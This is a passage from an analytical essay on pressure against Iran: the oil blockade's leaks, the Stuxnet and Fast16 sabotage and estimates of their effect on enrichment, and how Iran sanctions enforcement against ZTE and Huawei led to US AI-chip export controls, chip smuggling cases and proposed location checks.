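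The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that more than 180 cargoes of gas, fuel and petrochemicals, worth about $1 billion, got through the blockade. The US military says it stopped $33 billion of oil. Ships unloaded over a third of the cargoes that got through in the UAE, whose central bank had ordered the investigation of Banque Misr's branches after the American warning. Iran also sent oil by truck to Iraq and across the Caspian Sea to Russia.

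Economic harm is even harder to attribute than lost exports, because the blockade took months to affect Iran's income. Kpler's *US blockade* estimated in April that Iran had 124 million barrels in tankers outside the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, mostly near Singapore and China. The United States had recently seized at least four tankers, but Iran could still sell some of this oil, so Kpler expected the blockade to hurt revenue only after three or four months, and then to cost Iran $200 million to $250 million a day. At that rate, the $1.8 billion that FinCEN traced through Banque Misr over two and a half years equals seven to nine days of lost sales. Even with the pause in June and July, the losses were likely to become serious at about the time Bessent announced his campaign. U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* noted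 that Iran had no oil left at sea outside the blockade.

Iran has responded to the combined pressure partly with force. Bloomberg counted 15 incidents involving ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz in August, 18 in September and 25 in the first two weeks of October. Chinese refineries competed with other buyers for replacement crude, which raised oil prices and freight rates. On 4 December the blockade was still in force and Iranian attacks were still increasing, according to UANI's *Iran Shipping Update* (2026).

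## Stuxnet: sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

Export controls and sanctions can keep new equipment from a nuclear programme, but they cannot remove what it already has. Between 2007 and 2010, attackers almost certainly working for the United States and Israel used a worm, a self-copying computer program, to break centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered the worm in mid-2010 and named it Stuxnet. No Security Council resolution authorised the attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it was legal.

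### Who built it

Neither government has admitted building Stuxnet. The code is the best evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. Symantec, an American security company, analysed it and found that the worm was harmless to most of the computers it infected. It activated only when it detected the arrangement of equipment at Natanz, according to Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* (2011). This suggests that the worm was built by a government that knew the plant in detail, but does not identify which one.

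Iran confirmed that it had been attacked. Albright, Brannan and Walrond quote two Iranian statements from November 2010 in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010). President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that hostile software had caused "problems for a limited number of our centrifuges". Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, blamed "Westerners" but said his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

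The evidence that specifically implicates the United States and Israel comes mostly from unnamed sources. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (New York Times, 2011) cited unnamed computer scientists, enrichment experts and former officials in describing a joint American and Israeli project that had some help, "knowing or unknowing", from Germany and Britain. Unnamed intelligence and military experts also told the newspaper that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear site, on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. In 2012 David Sanger, a reporter at the newspaper, also citing unnamed officials, described a wider campaign, code-named Olympic Games, that began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Barack Obama.

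Published accounts disagree about when the project began. The 2011 article traced it to the last months of the Bush administration. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, dates it earlier in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026). She writes that the developers registered internet addresses for communicating with the worm in November 2005 and tested it in the United States in early 2006, that Bush approved the operation after seeing the results, and that a Dutch mole installed the worm in Iran in the autumn of 2007. Outsiders can't easily check her account of the test, the briefing or the mole. But the earlier date is more likely because, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), Symantec later identified a version that was apparently active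 by late 2007.

According to Zetter, the attackers wanted to cause a long series of failures that Iranian engineers could not explain, slowing enrichment and allowing more time to bring Iran back to negotiations. Sanger reported another motive, to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Natanz. Neither government has published its orders, so both motives are inferences from the code and private conversations with officials.

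### How it damaged centrifuges

A centrifuge rotor normally spins close to the speed at which it would burst. Spinning it 10% faster raises the stress in its wall by about 21%. Slowing a rotor can also break it, because it vibrates strongly at certain lower speeds. Too much gas inside can unbalance it.

The 2007 version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure in six of the 18 cascades in one section, or module, of the plant. A version released in 2009 made the centrifuges' rotors spin too fast and then too slowly. In both cases, the plant's operators saw normal readings on their screens.

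The disguise worked partly because Iran's IR-1 centrifuges often broke on their own. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that as many as 10% could fail in a year, or up to about 870 at a plant with 8,700 machines. An engineer who found some additional broken centrifuges would probably suspect bad parts or careless assembly. The German security consultant Ralph Langner, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet*, estimated that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went into hiding the attack. To prepare the pressure attack, Stuxnet's makers had to build a working cascade of IR-1s and run it with real uranium gas.

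They also had to get the worm into the plant, since its control systems had no internet connection. The mole may have done this in 2007. Later versions first infected five Iranian companies, and employees or contractors may then have carried the worm into Natanz without knowing it.

### Estimating the damage

IAEA inspectors recorded the first signs of damage without knowing about Stuxnet. They regularly counted the cascades at Natanz, each of which held 164 centrifuges. The oldest module, A24, ran fairly steadily throughout. The trouble was in the second, A26, as the figures collected by Albright and colleagues show:

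| Date | A26 cascades enriching | Under vacuum but not enriching | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On 2 November 2009 the whole plant had 8,692 centrifuges, of which 3,936 were enriching uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). By the end of January, Iran had disconnected machines in 11 of A26's cascades. Those cascades had room for 1,804 centrifuges, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) mentions only "a number" of disconnected machines. The agency still counted the 11 cascades as installed, so its total for the plant fell by just 82.

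The published reports therefore limit the possible range of damage but don't give a count of broken machines. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, or roughly six cascades (6 × 164 = 984) and between 11% and 12% of the peak number. Warrick's article supported the estimate two months later. IAEA cameras at the plant's doors had filmed workers removing crates of broken equipment, which inspectors then examined. Two European diplomats with access to the agency's files put the number of broken machines at 900 to 1,000.

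The New York Times wrote that the worm had wiped out roughly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. This probably means a fifth of the machines that were enriching. *IAEA Report on Iran* (Albright and Shire 2009) gave the number enriching as 4,920 in June 2009, and by November it had fallen by 984, exactly one fifth. But a centrifuge that has stopped enriching is not necessarily broken. In November the idle cascades in A26 were still under vacuum, and their rotors were probably still spinning.

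Even if 1,000 centrifuges broke, Stuxnet would not have caused every failure, because some centrifuges also break in normal operation. Warrick's count covers about six months. At a failure rate of 10% a year, a plant with 8,700 centrifuges would lose about 435 in that time without any attack. If only the roughly 3,900 centrifuges that were enriching failed at that rate, it would lose about 195. Subtracting those losses leaves about 450 to 800 failures attributable to Stuxnet or some other unusual cause.

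Several other causes are possible. Three months before anyone discovered the worm, Albright and Walrond (2010) examined the same inspection figures in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* and suggested that Iran might be repairing the centrifuges or moving them to another site. Iranian officials told the IAEA that they were replacing machines that had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing. The centrifuges in A26 might also have been badly made, but Albright and colleagues doubted this because it would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. The inspectors who examined the broken machines could not determine what had gone wrong.

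The timing fits Stuxnet fairly well. Salehi said in November 2010 that the virus had arrived "one year and several months" earlier, or around mid-2009, when cascades in A26 were beginning to drop out. But the worm looked for particular makes of equipment, and neither the institute nor the IAEA could confirm that Natanz used them. The code leaves little doubt that the attackers targeted Natanz. The claim that they broke about 1,000 machines there is plausible, but it depends on the timing and on accounts from anonymous diplomats.

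### Did it delay Iran?

If Stuxnet delayed the nuclear programme, Iran should have produced less enriched uranium than it otherwise would have. The table gives the plant's output of uranium gas enriched to about 3.5% and the average enrichment work per machine, in separative work units.

| Period | Output, kg a month | Centrifuges enriching at end of period | Work per machine, units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
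| August–October 2009 | 86 | 3,936 | 0.64 |
| November 2009–January 2010 | 117 | 3,772 | 0.92 |
| February–May 2010 | 120 | 3,936 | 0.90 |
| May–August 2010 | 116 | 3,772 | 0.92 |
| August–October 2010 | 133 | 4,816 | 0.78 |
| Year to August 2011 | about 150 | about 6,000 | 0.74 (last three months) |

The figures come from successive analyses by the institute, including Albright, Stricker and Walrond's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) and Albright and Walrond's *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (2011). Most of the output figures are Iran's own estimates, but they seem reliable. When inspectors measured the plant's uranium in November 2009, they found slightly more than Iran had estimated.

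Output rose by more than a third while Iran was disconnecting much of A26. The 11 disconnected cascades probably came from the 12 that were already idle in November, so removing them probably did not reduce current production. Albright and Walrond add that most of the machines still enriching were in the older module and may have worked better all along. Average output per machine could therefore have risen just because the worst machines had dropped out.

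In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, used the IAEA's data to argue that Stuxnet achieved little. Barzashka calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and concludes that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) explains that the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers could then fix. Iran's total production of low-enriched uranium grew by more than half between January and October 2010, which supports the argument that the effect was small but is weaker evidence of a net benefit. Iran had many other reasons to add centrifuges and improve security, and its output might have grown faster without the attack.

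In early 2010 each centrifuge that was enriching produced about 0.031 kilograms a month. At that rate, another 1,000 machines would have added about 370 kilograms in a year, or roughly three months of the plant's output. This estimate probably overstates Stuxnet's effect, because many of the lost machines were not enriching before they disappeared and some would have broken anyway.

The institute's researchers thought the delay was more useful. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that in February 2011 they called the effect "significant", although they agreed that it had not slowed the accumulation of enriched uranium. They argued that centrifuges were hard to replace. Iran Times reports their estimate that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. It had installed 9,000, ordinary breakdowns had used up perhaps 1,000, and Stuxnet another 1,000.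 That left materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more, so losing 1,000 mattered. If so, sabotage would add to the effect of export controls, since each broken rotor used up maraging steel that Iran had trouble buying.

But Iran found the materials, and by late 2013 it had more than 15,000 IR-1s at Natanz alone. Either the estimate was too low or Iran's buyers had got around the controls. Stuxnet may also have done slower damage. In the year to August 2011, Iran needed about 5,860 centrifuges to produce 150 kilograms a month, when about 4,820 would have been enough a year earlier. Albright and Walrond suggest that abnormal speeds may have worn out machines that survived the attack, but the centrifuges were also ageing, and Iran may never have learned to make them well.

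The plant also stopped all enrichment for up to a week in November 2010. Albright and colleagues suspected Stuxnet, or an effort to remove it, but Iran gave no reason. At that autumn's rate, a full week's stoppage would have reduced output by about 30 kilograms.

Stuxnet was even less effective as coercion. In February 2010, just after disconnecting the cascades, Iran began enriching some uranium to nearly 20%. It did not accept limits until 2013, when it was under far heavier economic pressure. If Washington's aim was to keep Israel from bombing Natanz, Stuxnet may have achieved more than the output figures show, since Israel held off for years. But Israel had other reasons to wait, including American opposition and the difficulty of a raid.

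In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that the case was evidence against some writers' fear that computer attacks would let weak states and small groups cripple strong ones, because the attackers needed exceptional intelligence and engineering skill and had to limit the damage to stay hidden. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, he concluded that Stuxnet had produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The plant's monthly output is consistent with the idea that secrecy limited what the attackers could do, though it cannot measure their skill. They also seem to have known which control equipment the plant used, when even the IAEA did not.

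Langner expected later attackers to need much less, because many would not care about disguise and some might want the credit. Lindsay's argument is therefore strongest for secret attacks on guarded plants. *Stuxnet, revisited (again)* (Aanonsen, 2025) examines how the case came to establish the strategic importance of cyber operations, even though the measured damage was modest.

### Fast16 and other sabotage

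The Hacker News (2026) reported that in April 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, older sabotage software dating from 2005. One of them had found a sample in 2019 but could not work out its purpose until he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. Symantec confirmed the following month that Fast16 targeted computer simulations of nuclear explosions. It replaced correct results with slightly lower ones, so that engineers would think a workable bomb design had failed. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so repeating the simulation on another machine would give the same wrong answer.

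Zero Day quotes Albright, who thinks Fast16 targeted Iran but cannot rule out North Korea or Syria. A leaked American intelligence tool mentions Fast16, which suggests that the United States or an ally built it. Nobody has shown that Fast16 delayed anything. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed the work had resumed in 2005. If the Americans were right, Fast16 may have had few simulations to spoil. But its discovery suggests that Stuxnet was part of a broader campaign, since Stuxnet was in development at about the same time.

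Saboteurs have also used physical means. Albright and colleagues cite a New York Times report that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges, though the damage was limited. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to The Intercept (2021). Another explosion cut the site's electricity in April 2021, days before Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. Accounts of the damage conflicted, but according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, experts thought the blackout was probably meant to wreck centrifuges as well as stop them. The 2020 fire may have caused a longer delay than Stuxnet because it destroyed the means of replacing centrifuges.

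### What the attack cost

Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz because it had to copy itself widely to reach a plant with no internet connection. It infected tens of thousands of computers on three continents, including an estimated 60,000 or more in Iran. Most were unharmed, but some crashed, which led to the worm's discovery.

Once security companies had Stuxnet's code, anyone could study it. Warrick reported that Albright warned in 2011 that it was a "model code for all to copy and modify". Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, reports that somebody published a reconstruction of the source code in September 2026, apparently made with the help of AI. A copy is less dangerous than it sounds because it does not include the attackers' knowledge of a particular plant. Van Dine (2017), in *After Stuxnet*, was more worried about the example Stuxnet set, since an attack on another kind of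 nuclear facility could have far more serious consequences than broken centrifuges.

Iran has since built up its own hacking forces. Hackers linked to Iran erased data on tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi state oil company in 2012, and American prosecutors blamed Iranians for flooding American banks' websites with traffic from 2011 to 2013. Stuxnet gave Iran a motive for both attacks, but so did the oil and banking sanctions of those years.

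More recent attacks resemble Stuxnet more closely because they target industrial machinery. In 2026 Iran-linked hackers shut down a British power plant for four days and attacked water facilities in 12 American states (Paganini, *UK Power Plant Disabled for Four Days by Iran-Linked Hackers*, 2026). They also tampered with safety controls and weakened alarms, according to YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026). Iran was at war with the United States by then, so it had reason to attack regardless of Stuxnet. But Stuxnet had made it harder for Washington to argue that such targets were off limits in peacetime.

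Sabotage may also have damaged the inspections that outsiders depend on. In February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access (IAEA 2021). Iran's parliament had ordered this in a law passed days after a leading nuclear scientist was assassinated, but the law also demanded relief from sanctions, so the killing was not the only cause. The connection is clearer at Karaj, where an attack in June 2021 damaged a workshop that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the agency's cameras, said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used them, and did not agree to new ones until December. During those months the IAEA could not monitor how many centrifuge parts the workshop was making.

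## From Iran sanctions to controls on AI chips

American controls on AI chips grew partly out of the enforcement of sanctions on Iran. The United States accused two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE and Huawei, of breaking its embargo on Iran, and punished both by restricting what they could buy. The government rewrote a rule about goods made abroad to make the restrictions on Huawei work, then used the same kind of rule to keep advanced chips from all of China.

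### ZTE's missing parts

ZTE had built American components into network equipment and shipped it to Iran. In March 2017 it agreed to pay a record $1.19 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). The department also ordered a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE, but suspended it as long as the company kept to the settlement. A year later, according to a subsequent order in the case, ZTE admitted making false statements about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. The department activated the ban on 15 April 2018, to run until March 2025, according to the law firm Covington (2018).

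*Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018) explains that the ban covered even "common, off-the-shelf" American parts and commercial software. ZTE relied on American processors and Google's software for its phones and could not quickly replace either. Within four weeks the company, which employed about 75,000 people, announced that it had stopped its main operations.

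President Trump then decided to rescue ZTE, partly as a favour to China's president, Xi Jinping. The company paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the United States. The department lifted the ban in July, according to Kelley Drye's *U.S. Department of Commerce Lifts ZTE Denial Order* (2018). This coercion of a single company worked faster than anything the United States had tried against Iran. Chinese leaders also saw how easily Washington could close one of their largest technology firms.

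### Huawei and Skycom

The Huawei case began with Reuters articles from 2012 and 2013 about Skycom, a Hong Kong company that operated in Iran. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reported that Skycom had offered to sell at least €1.3 million of embargoed Hewlett-Packard equipment there. Huawei told its bank, HSBC, that Skycom was only a business partner. According to StratNews Global, prosecutors said that Huawei secretly controlled Skycom and that more than $100 million had moved through the American financial system as a result. They charged Huawei with bank fraud, alleging that it had deceived HSBC about payments that passed through New York.

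Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in December 2018 at the request of the United States. China detained two Canadians days later, and all three went home in 2021. A jury in Brooklyn did not reach a verdict on the company until 24 November 2026, more than seven years after the trade restrictions took effect. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, report that the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts but acquitted it of racketeering, the most serious charge. Huawei plans to appeal, and the judge will not sentence it until September 2027.

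### A list for goods

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, citing the Iran charges. The department created the list in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers that might divert goods to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. Anyone sending a listed company goods that fall under American export rules needs a licence, which officials usually refuse.

The Entity List restricts goods but not payments. An American company can legally pay Huawei patent royalties, but it cannot send Huawei a controlled chip without a licence. If the Treasury had designated Huawei instead, as it did Karl Lee's companies, American banks would have had to freeze the royalties. Designation would also have endangered phone companies and banks that dealt with Huawei in dozens of countries, which helps explain why Washington chose the narrower measure.

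Controls on goods are also harder to enforce than financial sanctions. A handful of banks in New York can check most dollar payments against a sanctions list, but thousands of distributors sell chips. A box of chips fits in a suitcase, and nobody can get the chips back once they reach Shenzhen.

### A chip designed in China and made in Taiwan

The Entity List left Huawei with an important source of chips. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed them in China, and TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, made them in Taiwan. Because the chips never entered the United States and contained few American parts, TSMC could keep delivering them in most cases.

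The government closed the gap with a foreign direct product rule, which applies export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Such rules date from the Cold War, but earlier versions covered few products. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, wrote a version for chips Huawei designed. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to almost any chip made with American tools if Huawei was a party to the sale.

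In October 2022 BIS wrote another version for advanced chips going to China, whoever the buyer was. Suppose that a Shanghai start-up with no connection to Huawei designs an AI chip and orders 10,000 of them from TSMC. Whether TSMC may deliver them depends on several steps:

1. **How TSMC makes the chip.** The rule applies if the factory, or a "major component" of it, is itself a product of American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential etching machine from California is therefore enough, and every advanced chip factory has several.
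2. **How powerful the chip is.** The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 400 × 16 = 6,400, above the main threshold of 4,800.
3. **Where the chip is going.** The start-up wants delivery in Shanghai, which is covered. Sending the chips through Dubai would not help, because the rule now applies to deliveries anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
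4. **Whether the sale needs a licence.** Coming under American rules does not by itself mean that a product needs one, as BIS (2022) has clarified. The answer also depends on the type of product, the buyer and the use. An AI chip this powerful needs a licence for China.

TSMC would therefore need permission from US officials to ship a Taiwanese product to a Chinese customer, and would expect a refusal. It has strong reasons to obey, because most of its revenue comes from North American customers and its factories could not run for long without American machines, spare parts and engineers. A South Korean refinery that turns down Iranian oil makes a similar calculation, but with chips the United States claims authority over the product itself.

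Front companies can get around this rule too. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC, which had officially stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

BIS has reused the method widely. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute, BIS announced versions for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. BIS says an act of Congress extended the method's use against Iran in July 2024 by widening an existing rule to cover more foreign-made goods.

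### A supply chain with few suppliers

The rule works because so few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chip industry with the nuclear one. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A buyer refused maraging steel by one mill can try another, but the most advanced lithography machines have no other supplier.

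| Step | Main location | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design software, used to lay out billions of transistors | United States | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits with light | Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type |
| Light-sensitive coatings and the machines that apply them | Japan | Tokyo Electron, JSR, Shin-Etsu |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC |
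| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor to feed it data | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung |

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength lets them print very fine lines. Older machines can print nearly as finely by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure adds to the cost and the risk of defects.

American companies also dominate several kinds of chipmaking machinery, but the United States could not control the whole chain alone. It also could not easily use the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group for dual-use goods, because that group decides by consensus and Russia is a member. It therefore negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose help it most needed. The Dutch had already held back a licence for extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019, after American lobbying. In January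 2023, both governments agreed in Washington to restrict more equipment. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on the more advanced of ASML's older machines followed in September.

The United States used both persuasion and pressure. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources built in San Diego, so Washington could claim authority over their export from the Netherlands. It claimed this authority over some older ASML models in October 2023, and the Dutch government took over their licensing a year later. In December 2024 BIS created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools and put controls on high-bandwidth memory. It exempted tool exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls. It did not exempt South Korea, so South Korean memory makers need American licences to sell to China.

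The negotiations gave China time to buy chipmaking machines. Chinese factories ordered so many before and after the Dutch controls that China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024. Those purchases were legal, and the machines now make many of Huawei's chips.

### What China can make

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after it lost access to TSMC, and it almost disappeared from the smartphone market outside China. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on older lithography machines. The rules had delayed Huawei's return by about three years.

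The gap in AI chips is much wider. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, will ship 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. The true gap is probably larger, because Nvidia's better software lets customers use more of each chip's power.

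Processors are no longer what limits Huawei most. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. The shortage is in memory, as Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows:

| Huawei chip | Estimated number, 2026 | Source of memory |
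|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory, much of which Huawei bought before the December 2024 controls. BIS had restricted AI chips more than two years earlier, and Huawei built a stockpile in the meantime. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

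Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits on top of one another, a method it calls LogicFolding, and to make chips equivalent to TSMC's 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce that generation in 2028 (Fortune, 2026), so success would cut Huawei's lag behind TSMC from about five years to three. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, partly because Nvidia will stack its own, denser circuits first.

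### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies also get Nvidia chips through smugglers. A typical scheme resembles the purchase of centrifuge parts through Dubai. A front company orders servers, names a false final user in South-East Asia, and has a broker send them on to China. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four American cases:

| Case | Amount alleged | Method |
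|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary, at least $510 million of them sent on to China | An intermediary in South-East Asia |
| Earthmade Computer | $300 million of servers | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, then China |
| Hao Global | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Labels reading "adapter modules" |
| Janford Realtor | 400 chips and $3.89 million in payments | A Florida company with an estate agent's name |

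Prosecutors charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor of Supermicro, a California server maker, but the company is not a defendant. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Sun had helped set up dummy servers to show an American inspector because the real ones had already gone to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Taiwan also indicted nine people in August 2026, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

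Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported missing or diverted, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. For example, if half of those chips reached China and outsiders had detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be about 560,000. Second, it estimated the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sold, which gave a median of about 700,000.

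The detection rate is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI allowed for a rate between 10% and 80%, and based its central figure partly on how often investigators catch tax evaders and corporate fraudsters. Other estimates of how many chips were smuggled are lower than Epoch AI's but overlap with its range. The think tank CNAS put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total equivalent to 452,000 H100s through 2025.

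Trade records offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, but such differences alone can't easily explain a $3.2 billion gap. Chinese police are unlikely to help close the gap, because selling these chips inside China is legal.

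### Chips that report their location

Smuggling on this scale has led to proposals for verifying where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. In one such check, a server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. It could be in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, but not in China.

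A slow response proves less, because networks are often congested. Smugglers could keep a chip offline, but its failure to respond would give inspectors a reason to visit. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case fooled an inspector who could see only boxes, but they could not have signed a message with the missing chips' keys.

Nvidia has objected to mandatory tracking and remote "kill switches", arguing that hackers could exploit them, but it has developed optional software that can report a chip's location. China also objects, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's H20 chip contained a back door. Location checks may therefore make American chips less attractive to lawful buyers as well as harder to smuggle. They would not affect chips already smuggled unless Nvidia could add the check through a software update, and the new owners would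 have no reason to install it.

### Changing American rules

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the rules. The October 2022 controls applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. BIS removed the connection-speed criterion a year later. Nvidia then introduced the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 was half the main threshold but whose fast memory made it good at running AI models. Epoch AI calculates that China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

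The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. It effectively banned the H20 in April 2025, abandoned President Biden's plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips in May, and allowed the H20 again in July. The Financial Times found that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China while the H20 was banned. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A November 2026 rule tightened the controls again, adding licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries and covering rented computing power.

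Frequent rule changes weaken export controls because buyers stock up whenever sales are allowed. They also make the policy hard to judge, since no version of the rules lasted long enough for researchers to observe its full effect.

### Delay or self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls can point to the difference in output. China has capable engineers, huge demand and generous state funding, yet its leading AI chip designer will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China's shortages are in memory and lithography, where export controls apply. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

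In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were only some months behind the best American ones, although Huawei's chips were about four years behind Nvidia's. Chinese developers can smuggle chips, rent them abroad, learn from published research and train models more efficiently. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. A shortage of computing power may also limit how many people can use a model more than it limits how good the best model is. The delay in hardware is well documented, but the delay in AI itself looks modest, and nobody can observe how strong Chinese models would be with unlimited chips.

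Critics argue that the controls have given Huawei a market it could not have won by itself. Chinese companies generally preferred Nvidia before the controls. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers were taking over as Nvidia retreated. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic firms to end up with nine-tenths of the market. Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Revenue from chip sales funds research that may eventually make the controls useless.

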